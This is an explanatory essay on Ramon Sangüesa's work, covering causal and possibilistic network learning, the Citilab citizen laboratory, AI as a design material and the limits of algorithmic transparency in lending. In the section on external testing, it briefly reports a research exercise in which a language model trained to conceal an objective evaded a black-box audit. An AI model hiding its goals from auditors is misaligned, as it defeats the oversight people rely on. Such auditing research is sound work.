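# Ramon Sangüesa on responsible and participatory AI in Spain

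## Sangüesa's career and his early research on learning causes from data

Ramon Sangüesa is a computer scientist in Barcelona. He started in machine learning, working on methods for learning causes from data, and later helped set up projects that involve citizens and designers in making technology. He wrote his doctoral thesis, on learning causal networks, at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in 1997. According to CCCB's *Ramon Sangüesa*, a biography from Barcelona's Centre for Contemporary Culture, by October 2015 he had spent 20 years researching and teaching at UPC. He had also directed application development at i2CAT, a Catalan internet research foundation, since its beginnings, and had co-founded Citilab, a public centre where residents develop their own technology projects with researchers and designers, where he was director for innovation. He held a master's degree in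 science communication and was an affiliated researcher at Columbia University's Center on Organizational Innovation. He was then coordinating the Data Transparency Lab, a joint initiative of MIT, the Mozilla Foundation, the Open Data Institute and the research arm of the telephone company Telefónica.

By January 2019 he was chief of research in technology and design at Elisava, a Barcelona school of design and engineering, according to the city magazine Barcelona Metròpolis. His most recent posts are at UPC. In May 2025 the university's informatics school introduced him as professor and coordinator of the AI degree (FIB, *Discussion of the challenges of AI*, 2025). A course guide for 2024–25, UPC's *Integrated Project of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists him as joint coordinating lecturer of a compulsory course in which students take problems from companies and build a first working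 product. The school's thesis calendar, FIB's *Properes lectures TFE*, lists him on an AI-degree thesis of 22 October 2026 about a multi-agent system to support clinical decisions.

### Causal and Bayesian networks

In the 1990s Sangüesa researched how a program could take a table of cases and draw a map of what influences what. Experts can draw such maps by hand, but the work is slow and difficult, so people wanted to automate it. Sangüesa co-wrote much of this work with Ulises Cortés, who was also at UPC. Their 1997 paper *Learning causal networks from data* surveys the methods then available. It defines a causal network broadly, as a graph whose nodes are variables and whose links represent causal associations between them. The links may have a direction, and may also have a weight for the strength of the association.

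Most of the research concerned one kind, the Bayesian network. This is a directed graph without cycles in which each variable has a probability that depends on its direct predecessors, known as its parents. Once the parents' values are known, earlier variables tell us nothing more about it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product of small local terms:

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \mathrm{parents}(x_i))$$

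The survey's example is a car. Battery, fuel and motor each have an arrow to "start", which has an arrow to "move". If all five variables are yes-or-no, a full table of their joint probabilities needs 31 independent numbers, while the network needs 13: one each for battery, fuel and motor, eight for "start" (one for each combination of its three parents) and two for "move".

Sangüesa and Cortés give figures for the last link. The car starts with probability 0.78. If it starts, it moves with probability 0.75; if it does not, it moves with probability 0.05. So the probability that it moves is

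$$0.78 \times 0.75 + 0.22 \times 0.05 = 0.585 + 0.011 = 0.596$$

The same numbers also allow reasoning from effect to cause, which diagnosis requires. The car stands still with probability 0.404. Cases where it never started account for 0.22 × 0.95 = 0.209 of that, so the chance that a stationary car failed to start is 0.209/0.404, or about 52%.

The same figures also fit a network with the arrow drawn the other way, from "move" to "start". In that network, the car moves with probability 0.596, and the probability that it has started is 0.98 if it moves and 0.48 if it does not. These values reproduce every joint probability of the original network exactly, so no number of observations of these two variables could favour one network over the other, even though nobody believes that moving makes a car start.

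In their survey, Sangüesa and Cortés say that a causal discovery system needs a causation theory as well as data and a learning method. The theory states the conditions under which an association counts as causal. Some theories define causes by logical conditions and others by statistics. Some require that somebody could intervene on the cause, while others require only a regularity in nature. Theories also differ on how to tell the cause from the effect. The usual way is by time, but the approach that most AI researchers had adopted by then, from the American computer scientist Judea Pearl, instead infers the order from patterns of association among variables. The choice of theory limits what the finished model can be used for, so Sangüesa and Cortés advise choosing a theory before a method.

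### Possibility in place of probability

Nearly all of the methods in the survey measured uncertainty by probability. Sangüesa's own contribution was to learn networks using possibility distributions instead. A possibility distribution rates how possible each value of a variable is, from 0 to 1. The ratings need not add up to 1, and several values can be fully possible at once, which records that the data do not distinguish between them.

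Sangüesa, Cabós and Cortés (1998) argue in *Possibilistic conditional independence* that probability is the wrong tool when data are imprecise or ambiguous rather than merely random. Their examples are readings from several sensors whose chance of failing is unknown, and diagnosis where one symptom may point to more than one fault and the faults can occur together. They report meeting imprecise cases in their own applications and refer to a study of wastewater treatment plants.

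Probability theory has one definition of a conditional distribution, but possibility theory has several. One, which goes back to the statistician Arthur Dempster, divides the joint possibility of x and y by the possibility of y. Another leaves the joint possibility unchanged unless it equals the possibility of y, in which case it becomes 1. Independence is defined through conditioning, so it also has competing definitions. Sangüesa and colleagues therefore had to decide what it meant for two variables to be independent before they could learn anything from data.

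### How POSSCAUSE builds a network

Sangüesa and colleagues based their answer on similarity, so that x does not depend on y if learning the value of y leaves the distribution of x roughly unchanged. They called earlier definitions of similarity "fragile". A single deviant value made two distributions count as dissimilar, and similarity had no degrees, so the definitions could not show which of two variables had the stronger influence on a third. Sangüesa and colleagues instead set a tolerance and look at the values on which the two distributions agree to within it. Suppose a gauge can read low, medium or high, with possibilities 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and that these become 1, 0.75 and 0.1 once the position of a valve is known. With a tolerance of 0.1, the distributions agree on two of the three values, low and medium. The dependence measure built on this idea also gives a difference more weight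 when the value of y that produces it is more possible.

The POSSCAUSE algorithm (for "possibilistic causation") uses the measure to find causes. It first computes the dependence between every pair of variables, which takes at most n² comparisons for n variables, and lists the variables that depend on each one. These lists include indirect connections as well as direct ones. In the car example, "move" depends on "battery" only through "start".

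The second step removes indirect links. If x and z become independent once y is known, then y stands between them and z is dropped from x's list. This leaves a small cluster of direct neighbours around each variable, which the paper calls a "reduced sheath". The links do not have arrows yet. Each test holds only one variable fixed, which limits the computation needed but can miss some indirect links, because two variables connected along two separate routes may become independent only when something on each route is held fixed.

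Next come the arrows. The criterion here is non-specificity, the counterpart in possibility theory of entropy: it measures how many alternatives a distribution leaves open. At each level ρ between 0 and 1, one counts the values whose possibility is at least ρ, takes the logarithm to base 2, and averages over all levels:

$$U(\pi) = \int_0^1 \log_2 |\{x : \pi(x) \ge \rho\}| \, d\rho$$

A three-valued variable about which nothing is known, with possibilities 1, 1 and 1, scores log₂ 3, about 1.58. Possibilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 leave two values open up to level 0.5 and one above it, so the score is 0.5. For a whole network G, Sangüesa and colleagues add up what each variable contributes once its parents are known:

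$$U(G) = \sum_i \left[ U(x_i, \mathrm{parents}(x_i)) - U(\mathrm{parents}(x_i)) \right]$$

A lower total means a more precise network. For each variable x and each pair of its neighbours y and z, POSSCAUSE tries three arrangements (y → x → z, y ← x ← z and y ← x → z) and keeps the one with the lowest non-specificity. It then merges the oriented clusters into one graph, and reports failure if that graph contains a cycle. Each variable's cluster can be built separately, so the algorithm suits a parallel computer. An expert can also enter known dependencies, which the program accepts unless the data conclusively contradict them.

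Under the published definitions, the orientation step can't choose between the three candidate arrangements because they always tie. In the sum for y → x → z, most of the terms cancel, leaving U(x,y) + U(x,z) − U(x), and the other two arrangements give the same expression. In practice, something else must have decided between them, perhaps the order in which the program tried them or links that it had already fixed. This is the same ambiguity as the reversible arrow in the car example, but in a possibilistic setting.

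The list omits y → x ← z, in which two causes have a common effect. Sangüesa and colleagues leave it out because they require y and z to be independent once x is known, and two causes of one effect generally are not. For example, if a car fails to start and the battery is fine, an empty tank becomes more likely. Yet this is the only one of the four patterns that can be distinguished from the others in observational data. Battery, fuel and motor relate to "start" in this way in the survey's own example.

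### The tests

Sangüesa and colleagues tested two algorithms. The simpler one, HCS, adapts a method by Juan Huete of the University of Granada and recovers only networks with at most one route between any two variables. They ran it on a standard artificial example with five variables and 100 cases, and varied the threshold above which a dependence counted as real. Raising the threshold improved the network up to a point, but raising it further began to remove true links because the data could not support such a strict threshold. Networks with lower non-specificity also had fewer wrong links, which was the main evidence that the two measures belong together.

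The absolute results were modest. The data came as ordinary frequencies, so the program had to convert probabilities into possibilities. The researchers tried three conversion methods, and with each the mean number of incorrect links was close to four, in a problem where five variables form only ten pairs. HCS recovered the exact network when an expert supplied the order of the variables or the dependence relations, even if only for the variables with too little evidence in the data. Without that help, changing the order of the variables in the data file could produce quite a different network.

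Sangüesa and colleagues tested POSSCAUSE on ALARM, a well-known test database of 20,000 cases generated from a network about emergencies under anaesthesia. Because the true network is known, one can count the links that the algorithm wrongly adds or misses. They compared POSSCAUSE with K2, an algorithm by Gregory Cooper and Edward Herskovits that looks for the most probable network given the data. K2 is given the order of the variables, so it doesn't have to work out which of two linked variables comes first. POSSCAUSE was not given this order, which they suggest is why some wrong links remained however many cases they added. They call its performance "acceptable" compared with K2's and do not claim that it was better.

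The number of spurious links fell quickly as the number of cases grew, then levelled off, but much the same set of links stayed missing at every sample size. The link between variables 21 and 17, for instance, was repeatedly absent, and when the researchers inspected the data they found only weak evidence that the two were related. They suspected that converting probabilities to possibilities lost information about dependencies, and were looking for a way to extract possibilities directly from data. Some other links were dropped in the merging step because they would have closed a cycle.

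This test provides little evidence for or against using possibility. The argument for possibility was that real data are imprecise, but ALARM is a clean probabilistic simulation, and every possibility in the test was derived from a probability. Sangüesa and colleagues expected much better results on noisier data, where methods based on probability do less well, and were still working on those experiments. The ALARM score also doesn't show whether the arrows were right, because it is the sum of surplus and missing links, and they report no separate count of reversed ones.

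### Belief networks and causal networks

The 1998 paper ends with a doubt about the word "causal". Belief network is the general name for graphs of this type, whatever measure of uncertainty they use, and many researchers treated belief networks and causal networks as the same thing. Sangüesa and his colleagues wrote that this "may be too rapid an identification". When experts build a network by hand, they tend to link causes to effects, and the independences that the graph implies usually hold. But a graph that gets all the independences right may still have arrows that correspond to no cause. They planned to test whether the axioms for causal relevance that Pearl had developed with David Galles hold for possibilities, and then to add a module to POSSCAUSE that would criticise the networks it produced. This is a large concession for a paper with "causal network learning" in its subtitle,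 but the evidence of the orientation step supports it.

Sangüesa also tried to get others to work on the neglected parts of the field. He and Cortés chaired a workshop on causal networks in Lisbon in November 1998, which drew more than 20 submissions from six countries. In *New perspectives on Causal Networks*, Sangüesa and Cortés (2000) introduce a selection of the papers and list topics they thought had received too little attention: criteria for causality other than conditional independence, ways of using prior knowledge, methods that scale to databases with very many variables, and practical applications.

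More data or computing power cannot remove the ambiguity of causal direction, because it is a mathematical property of observational data. Researchers work around it with experiments, with assumptions about the form of the relationships or the noise in them, and more recently with suggestions from language models about which direction is plausible.

### Reputation from a social network

A few years later Sangüesa was working with a different kind of graph, in which the nodes are people or software agents and the links are social ties. In 2002 he published *Extracting Reputation in Multi Agent Systems by Means of Social Network Topology* with Josep M. Pujol and Jordi Delgado. Online marketplaces usually computed a member's reputation from the ratings that others left after a transaction, which required people to rate one another and to do it honestly. Pujol, Sangüesa and Delgado proposed using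 a member's place in the community's network instead, so that no ratings were needed. Their algorithm, NodeRanking, gives each member a degree of authority that depends on the authority of those who link to them, much as Google's PageRank does for web pages. A link from a well-regarded member therefore counts for more than one from an unknown member. But the method measures standing, which is only indirect evidence of conduct. A well-connected member who starts to cheat keeps a high score until other people's links change, and an honest but unknown newcomer starts near the bottom.

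## Citizens and designers as makers of technology

Sangüesa's work on networks of people and software agents led him to study how groups invent things together. In the personal statement that opens his *Curriculum Vitae*, written around 2011, he says the work of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gradually shifted his interest from technology to organisation and design. By then he was convinced that people "need, want and enjoy building together" and that new kinds of organisation could help them do it.

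He makes the full argument in *La tecnocultura y su democratización* (2013), an article first published in Catalan in 2012. "Technoculture" is the sociologist Salvador Giner's word for a culture in which computers store and send information and also take over decisions. Sangüesa's examples include financial trading and supply chains, where linked systems already made many decisions without human involvement. He objects to writers who treat technology as neutral or as something that evolves by its own laws. He thinks they leave out the social processes that shape it, and so make its spread look unstoppable.

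Sangüesa takes from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg a distinction between "strategic" participants, who influence how technology develops, and "subjugated" ones, who only consume the result. Feenberg's remedy was mainly public debate. Sangüesa thinks this overlooks that digital tools are also means of production, and that people who can make things with them gain influence. In open-source software projects, for example, contributors earn a say in decisions by showing competence in shared work. So for him, making technoculture more democratic means increasing the number of people who can design digital systems critically. Classes in programming or web design are not enough, since people also need to understand the social side of the systems they design.

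He compares laboratories using Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which puts merely educating people near the bottom and giving them control at the top. He considers a laboratory more democratic the more agency people gain in it and the more they share in its decisions.

The argument implies that people must become competent before they can decide, which Sangüesa calls a very hard requirement. Voters in an election don't have to meet it. He also warns that rewarding merit can recreate an elite of those who already know how things work.

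### How Citilab works

Sangüesa tried out these ideas mainly at Citilab, in Cornellà de Llobregat, a town next to Barcelona. He co-wrote a proposal for it in 1998 and designed new methods there as co-founder and director of innovation. Citilab opened in September 2007 according to his CV, but in November according to Galaso (2013), in *Metodología de innovación con ciudadanos por el CitiLab de Cornellà*.

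According to Sánchez's *So what do you want to do?*, a grant from the European Regional Development Fund paid for turning Can Suris, an old factory, into the laboratory. The Spanish industry ministry supported the project, and local authorities also invested. *Cornellà, Spain*, the entry for the international Guangzhou Award, gives Citilab's aim as "innovation literacy", a step beyond teaching people to use computers.

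Under the original design, residents could bring their own ideas for projects. A group would form around each project, with some people contributing and others learning, and the staff would support them. Galaso, who was Citilab's head of projects, says newcomers usually start in a learning group, where they are introduced to digital tools and begin working in teams. Each project has to produce something the community can use. As a group gains experience, the staff teach it designers' methods, such as studying users and building rough prototypes, and put it in touch with universities and technology centres with specialist knowledge. Galaso also recommends having sociologists and anthropologists study what participants want and what motivates them. A laboratory of this kind takes two to four years to set up.

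Some projects were small and local. In SenseTinta, residents with no knowledge of digital technology designed an online magazine. In SporTic, teenagers from a football team learned to film their matches, direct the live video and broadcast it on the web.

Galaso follows a larger project, RECECO, from start to finish. Several Spanish centres similar to Citilab wanted a shared online platform to store what they had made and work together. Citilab first brought them together to define their needs and sketch the platform. No existing software suited them, and the early versions written by a hired company did not meet the requirements. Citilab then turned to its own community of Scratch enthusiasts. Scratch is a programming language for children based on Smalltalk, and the enthusiasts could build the platform in Smalltalk.

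The centres led on what the platform should do, and the programmers proposed how to do it. The centres checked each proposal using rough prototypes before anyone wrote the final code. The group then built the platform piece by piece, and Citilab was the first centre with a programme for filling it with content and using it. Amateurs had contributed to a working product after a professional firm had failed. But Galaso's account includes no figures for how much the centres used the platform. Because the original request came from institutions, the case also provides little evidence about whether an ordinary resident could start a project of this size.

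### Copying the model, and who controls it

In 2009 Barcelona's Centre for Contemporary Culture invited Sangüesa to a session called *I+C+i. Citilab model?* to discuss whether cultural organisations could work in the same way. He argued that a technology centre can also be a cultural centre. When someone asked where the project would be in five years, he replied that with a rigid structure fixed in advance "we run the risk of coming to a halt". He also said that companies and public administrations were looking to living labs, which develop and test products with users in real settings, but that Citilab wanted to go further.

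He wrote afterwards that a cultural institution should copy Citilab's way of working more than its building. It would need to listen to people and find out whether they felt able to take part, since many were convinced that digital innovation was closed to them. It would also need to connect digital skills to things that already mattered to them, such as expressing themselves or finding a job, because many people, he noted, have no interest in learning to make a podcast for its own sake. His advice was based on experience, but Citilab was less than two years old, and the session included no results from a cultural institution that had tried this approach.

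Sangüesa was much more critical of Citilab in the 2013 article. He was probably a former insider by then, since the article's bibliography lists a 2010 text of his called "Life after Citilab". He says that Citilab taught residents to design but gave them no way to turn those skills into a share in running the place. Management chose the projects behind closed doors, and residents had no voice or vote on where projects and resources went. Annual planning followed whatever grants the Spanish government and the EU were offering, which could pull the centre away from what its own community needed.

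He contrasts this with Medialab Prado in Madrid, which published open calls for projects and collaborators, shared leadership of each line of work, and had a policy for managing what participants produced as common property. Psegiannaki and García-Triviño (2025), in *Medialab Prado como laboratorio ciudadano en el contexto tecnocultural, urbano y arquitectónico*, likewise say that the lab promoted production as an open process in place of the traditional exhibition. Ownership matters to Sangüesa because people who give ideas and labour without sharing in the results may be working for somebody else. Galaso agrees that everyone involved should know what reward to expect, which need not be money.

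Sangüesa thought a citizen laboratory could become one of four lesser things: a training centre for computer access, a laboratory for experts, a living lab led by others, or a business incubator. The European Network of Living Labs now lists Citilab as a member. The network's profile, *Citilab Cornellà*, describes it as a mixture of training centre, research centre and incubator for businesses and social initiatives. This description is close to his list of risks, although a centre could do all of these things and still give residents a vote.

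### AI as a design material

In 2019 Sangüesa returned to design in "AI as a Design Material", an essay written with Ariel Guersenzvaig, a design theorist at Elisava, to introduce an issue of the journal Temes de Disseny. Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig suggest that designers treat AI as an unusual material. Designers can predict how plywood and aluminium will behave because both obey well-known physical laws. An AI system is much harder to predict in detail, and it may keep changing after the designer has finished.

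Their example is a program that recognises dogs. In older systems, people tried to describe a dog in advance as having up to four legs, up to two ears, and so on. This never quite worked, because the world is too varied. A learning system instead receives millions of labelled pictures and finds numerical patterns in them. Its designer chooses the pictures and the learning method but never writes down what the system will treat as a dog, so there is no specification to check its behaviour against.

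The comparison with plywood combines two separate problems. A system that keeps learning from new data can change while people are using it, as if a table slowly changed shape. Regular checks after release help with this. Many systems stop learning before release, but they can still surprise their designers when they receive an input that nobody tested. This calls for wider testing before release, and people from outside the design team can suggest cases the team would miss.

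The essay uses the idea of agency to connect AI with design. In AI, agency has two main meanings. In the weaker sense, an agent acts for somebody else and its goals are a translation of theirs, as when a program books the train its owner asked for. In the stronger sense, an agent pursues its own goals and can start acting whenever its surroundings reach a certain state. A program that watches prices, judges when a trip is worth making and books it unasked comes closer to this sense. In the 2013 article, agency mostly meant the ability of citizens to shape technology. That ability can conflict with the agency of AI systems, because the more a system decides by itself, the less its user may have left to decide.

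Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig think that this strains user-centred design, the practice of studying the people who will use a product and testing it with them. The practice assumes that users are human, but the user of a booking service may now be another program, which needs data in a predictable format more than a clear page layout. People and learning systems also adapt to each other, so a designer's test results may soon be out of date. The essay points to newer approaches, including "thing ethnography", which studies a setting from the point of view of the objects in it. Still, a program that books trains is usually acting for a person, who has to deal with a wrong ticket. Designers may need extra methods for software users, but they still have reason to ask people what they need.

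Data scientists and designers also judge a finished model differently. Data scientists use statistical measures such as accuracy, which do not translate directly into designers' concerns, such as the quality of a person's experience. Suppose one model sorts 1,000 photographs with 40 mistakes and marks none of them as uncertain. Another makes 60 mistakes but marks 50 of them as uncertain, so the user can check them. The first is more accurate, but the second leaves only ten mistakes unmarked, and many people would find it easier to work with. Users also need to understand why a system acted as it did, which is hard with learning systems. Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig see teams that combine both professions as the only way forward for now.

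The essay, written for professional designers, says that every design carries norms, as a speed bump does when it makes drivers slow down, so designers must prepare for the ethical side of their work. But it says little about citizens' power to decide. It recommends teams of specialists and treats ordinary people mostly as users whom designers should understand and protect. By the test Sangüesa set in 2013, even a very considerate team of this kind would leave the public near the bottom of the ladder.

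### How well participation works

The methods of citizen laboratories are much better documented than their effects. In *Radical innovation in the post-COVID city*, a 2024 undergraduate thesis comparing five Spanish laboratories, Cuesta Fernández notes that researchers had hardly explored the wider effects of such experiments in Spain.

In 2019 the Catalan government launched Collaboratory Catalunya, a network of digital living labs. In *Assessing the Impact of Responsible Digital Social Innovation*, Canseco-López and Martorell Camps (2025) evaluate the network. They sent a 25-question survey to 336 people, received 104 valid replies (31%), and interviewed 15 people, ten of whom had answered the survey. They report better collaboration between sectors and faster adoption of digital methods in public and private organisations. In the interviews, men tended to stress wider professional networks,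 while women tended to stress the practical benefits of digital tools and digital inclusion.

These results show what active participants thought of the project. The researchers chose people who were easy to reach, starting with regular participants, so people who had lost interest or never joined were unlikely to be included. The study had no comparison group. Only 24 of the 104 respondents came from civil society, and the rest worked in industry, universities or public administration. At least 92 had higher education, as did all 15 interviewees. Respondents were too unevenly spread across sectors for the researchers to analyse each sector separately, so it is impossible to tell whether citizens were as satisfied as companies. Both researchers work at i2CAT, which Sangüesa helped to found and which has long been close to Citilab, so the assessment is not fully independent.

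The figures support a common objection to participatory design, that the participants are few and unrepresentative. Even if all 336 people had replied, they could not have represented the roughly eight million inhabitants of Catalonia. Critics also say that designers consult people too late. In Galaso's model of Citilab, public bodies and companies bring the needs and residents help to meet them. If a council has already decided to rank housing applicants by computer, for example, residents can help make the application form clearer but can't object to the ranking.

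A group's size and make-up matter more for some tasks than for others. If an applicant with no fixed address shows that the form cannot be completed without one, the council has learned of a real fault, however unusual that applicant may be. A small group with varied experience can find many such faults. But elected representatives, or a panel drawn by lot to reflect the population, should decide for everyone whether to use the ranking at all. To avoid consulting people too late, the council should involve them before it commits itself. Sangüesa's complaint about Citilab supports this, since he wanted residents to have a say over projects and resources as well as help carry out the projects.

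Under this reply, people must still become competent first, which tends to favour those with free time and a good education. RECECO suggests a way to avoid this requirement, since the centres decided what the platform was for and judged the prototypes without needing to know Smalltalk. Housing applicants could likewise judge which mistakes are acceptable, and what should happen after one, without being able to build the model. Expertise also doesn't guarantee success. *Failed Co-Creation* (Vidal-Rojas, Cereceda-Otárola and colleagues, 2022) describes a Barcelona project in which experts together designed a prototype that "died before it even existed".

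Participation is harder to organise for a general-purpose AI model because nobody knows in advance who will use it or for what. A citizen laboratory can help more when a school or council adapts such a model to one job, because the laboratory can then identify the people the system will affect and invite them while the plan can still change.

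## Why publishing data and code does not make an algorithm accountable

To object to a computer's decision, people need to find out how the computer reached it. Sangüesa's 2018 essay *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic transparency: "it's complicated"*, published in English, Catalan and Spanish, explains why this is difficult.

Sangüesa begins with the power that data gives companies and governments. They first used data to analyse what people had done, then to predict what they would do, and now also to steer them through recommendations, search results and automatic decisions. The people affected have far less data and far fewer means of processing it. Sangüesa sees some consensus that they should regain their agency. The various proposals all demand algorithmic transparency, by which he means being able to find out which data a system uses, who uses them and why, and how they lead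 to a decision. Other writers use the term differently, and Páez (2025), in *Transparencia, explicabilidad y confianza en los sistemas de aprendizaje automático*, notes that it has no standard definition.

### One refused loan

One of Sangüesa's examples is a refused loan. Suppose a bank's program turns down Marta's application. She first learns which data the bank used: her income, her debts and how long she has lived at her address. This helps, because she can correct the record if it includes a debt she has paid off. Sangüesa calls European data protection law commendable but only "a first, tentative step" at this level. Marta still doesn't know how the bank got from her data to a refusal. The list of data also leaves out the earlier customers' loans that the bank may have used to work out whom to refuse.

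So Marta asks for the code. If the bank uses a simple points rule, the code may be all she needs. Suppose the rule adds two points for each €1,000 of income and five for each year at the same address, and subtracts three for each €1,000 of debt. Applicants need 70 points. Marta earns €30,000, has lived at her address for two years and owes €10,000, so she gets 60 + 10 − 30 = 40 points, and she can see from the code why she fell short.

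Most programs are longer and messier than this. Sangüesa considers access to the code essential, but warns that even experts may not understand it. He says that 95% of normal software code is never executed, partly because earlier programmers did not always record why they wrote it, and their successors leave it alone for fear of unknown effects. He gives no source for the figure, but his argument doesn't depend on it, since even a little unexplained code can mislead a reader. Unused code is one of the easier obstacles to understanding a program, because the bank can record which lines run when the program processes Marta's application and ignore the rest.

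Neural networks are a harder case. Their code can be short and clear, because it mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers. The network's behaviour depends on those numbers, which come from training on past loans rather than from a programmer. An outsider can reproduce Marta's refusal only if the bank publishes the numbers along with the code, and may still not know why it happened. Sangüesa says that even the experts who programmed such a system may be unable to explain some of its behaviour.

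If the experts do work it out, they still have to explain it to Marta in words she understands. Sangüesa considers programs that would interpret an algorithm's behaviour and explain it in language suited to the person affected. He thinks this work is very difficult and always close to an "infinite regression", in which each explanation needs another in different terms. If a program writes the explanation, somebody also has to check that program.

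Marta may now understand why the bank refused her and still object. An explanation identifies what caused the decision, while a justification gives an ethical or legal reason why the decision is acceptable. Sangüesa asks whether people would accept as a justification that a loan would have increased the bank's risk, or that someone missed out on a grant because the system favours minorities whom funders had systematically excluded. Technical detail can't settle either case. The bank might also give a respectable reason, such as Marta's debts, when the program had rejected her because of her postcode. She therefore also needs the explanation to check that the justification fits the decision the bank actually made.

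Sangüesa says fairness is difficult to translate into technical terms. Suppose 80 of the 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, but only 60 of the 100 in another. A program that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80 people from the first group and 60 from the second, so the approval rates would be unequal. To approve 70 from each, the bank would have to refuse ten people who would repay and lend to ten who would not. Programmers can build either version, but the data and the code don't determine which one is fair.

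### The Data Transparency Lab

Sangüesa names three initiatives that tried to turn values such as fairness and traceability into methods for building AI. One was the Data Transparency Lab, which he coordinated. According to an announcement by Telefónica, a centre at the University of Surrey was also a founder, along with the four named earlier.

The lab mainly paid other researchers to build tools. According to Blogthinkbig's *300,000 euro funding, 6 projects* (2015), the lab's first call drew more than 60 applications. A committee of specialists assessed them, and a board with one member from each of the lab's four founders chose six projects. Each received €50,000. At Princeton, for example, Arvind Narayanan and Steven Englehardt planned to use their OpenWPM platform for a monthly census of tracking on a million websites, and to let people with little expertise analyse the results.

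Another grant went to Ángel Cuevas and Raquel Aparicio at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid for the Facebook Data Valuation Tool, a browser plug-in that estimates how much money a user makes for Facebook. *Large-scale analysis of user exposure to online advertising in Facebook* explains the method. The user enters a country, gender, age and relationship status, and the tool looks up what advertisers have recently paid to reach people with that profile. It then counts the advertisements the user sees and clicks. If advertisers pay €2 per thousand views and €0.30 per click, someone who sees 40 advertisements and clicks on one has earned Facebook about 8 + 30 = 38 cents. More than 7,000 people had installed the plug-in by the time of the 2018 study.

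The plug-in needs no access to Facebook's code and gives users a figure they can understand at once. But it doesn't show why Facebook chose a particular advertisement for them, or whether the exchange is fair.

By 2017 the lab was asking for tools to detect algorithmic bias and discrimination, according to Telefónica's *Data Transparency Lab Grants Program Call for Proposals 2017* (2017). Telefónica's *Data Transparency Lab announces the projects granted with €50,000* (2017) lists six more grants, including one for FA*IR, a search tool meant to treat groups fairly when ranking people, for instance in recruitment. Somebody still has to decide which groups the tool should protect and how strongly.

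The 12 projects from 2015 and 2017 were also limited in scope. They covered websites, apps, connected devices and social media. None was about lending or specifically about how phone companies use their own customers' data, although a phone company had helped found the lab and sat on the board that awarded the first grants. The founders hoped that transparency would preserve trust in digital services, but Páez regards this link as more of an assumption than a finding. Someone who learns how much a company tracks them may reasonably trust it less.

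### Social practice and unequal risk

Sangüesa says that technical initiatives of this kind often fail because part of the solution lies in the surrounding social and political practices. He doesn't name one that failed this way, but Marta's loan shows how it could happen. Suppose her bank had turned away most applicants from her neighbourhood for years. It would have few records of anyone there repaying a loan, so the data used to train a program would contain little evidence in their favour. Better code would not supply the missing records, and the bank would have to lend to some of these people and see whether they repaid. Even a good program can do harm if the staff treat its score as final and nobody has the authority to hear Marta's side.

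Sangüesa criticises the main centres of AI development for taking so long to look beyond their technical work. He wants technical solutions to implement ethical and legal frameworks. He suggests that the spread of AI ethics committees may be repeating what happened in biology when bioethics developed.

The comparison comes from his view of AI as a "risk technology", an idea he takes from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck. Sangüesa says such a technology affects whole systems, and its risks fall unevenly on the population. Citing Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, he says AI-guided decisions have so far affected the most vulnerable groups most. If ten banks buy the same scoring program, a single fault in it can lead all ten to refuse Marta. A refusal also harms someone who needs a car to get to work more than someone with savings.

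This shows a weakness in transparency for individuals. Marta could receive a full account of her own refusal and still not know that the bank refuses people like her more often than others. Somebody has to compare many decisions to find that out.

### Testing a system from outside

Auditors can skip Sangüesa's steps of reading and understanding the code and still detect whether a program treats men and women differently. They might send a bank 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one says the applicant is a man and the other says a woman. If the program approves 600 of the men and 540 of the women, it is treating them differently.

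A program can treat every pair alike and still approve, for example, 60% of men and only 50% of women among real applicants. This can happen if it marks down part-time workers and more women than men work part-time. Because the auditors keep working hours the same within each pair, their test can't detect this gap. They can find it by comparing real applicants, but they then need another test to discover its cause. Neither method establishes whether a bank is justified in marking down part-time work.

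Audits also depend on how much access the auditors have. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers trained a language model to conceal an objective. A team that could only send the model text and read its replies failed to find the objective. A typical loan program takes far fewer kinds of input and has not been trained to conceal anything, so it should be easier to test. Auditors can still miss a problem that affects a group they did not think to check.

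Counterfactual explanations help the individual applicant more directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, also use the example of a refused loan. The applicant earned £30,000 and would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Such an explanation states which values led to the result and what changes to them would have led to a different one, with everything else staying the same. Wachter and colleagues want it to help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change next time. It avoids two of Sangüesa's obstacles, since nobody has to describe the inside of the model and the explanation is already in ordinary language.

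Under the points rule, Marta is 30 points short. She would have got the loan with €15,000 more income, with no debts, or after another six years at her address. Wachter and colleagues say that an ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but which change is smallest depends on how it is measured. In euros, paying off her €10,000 of debt is a smaller change than earning €15,000 more. In proportion, the pay rise is smaller, because it increases her income by half, while paying off the debt reduces it by 100%. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several counterfactuals in many cases and considering what the person can really change.

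A bank that gives only one counterfactual can choose the least embarrassing. Suppose its program also counts postcodes, and Marta would have got the loan at an address two streets away. The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got it with a higher income, and leave out the postcode. Even a complete set of counterfactuals describes only how the model would respond. Wachter and colleagues don't require the model to be right about the world, so the statement about income isn't evidence that people who earn more are more likely to repay. Marta also can't learn from it whether the required income is reasonable, or whether the bank will still use the same model when she applies again.

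### What researchers can now see inside a neural network

Sangüesa's remark about neural networks is still partly true, but researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have made a lot of progress since 2018. A network is made of many small units called neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in its input. In 2023, a project that Nick Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that, counting positive and negative responses separately, roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% are not yet understood. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" during training. Cammarata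 warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

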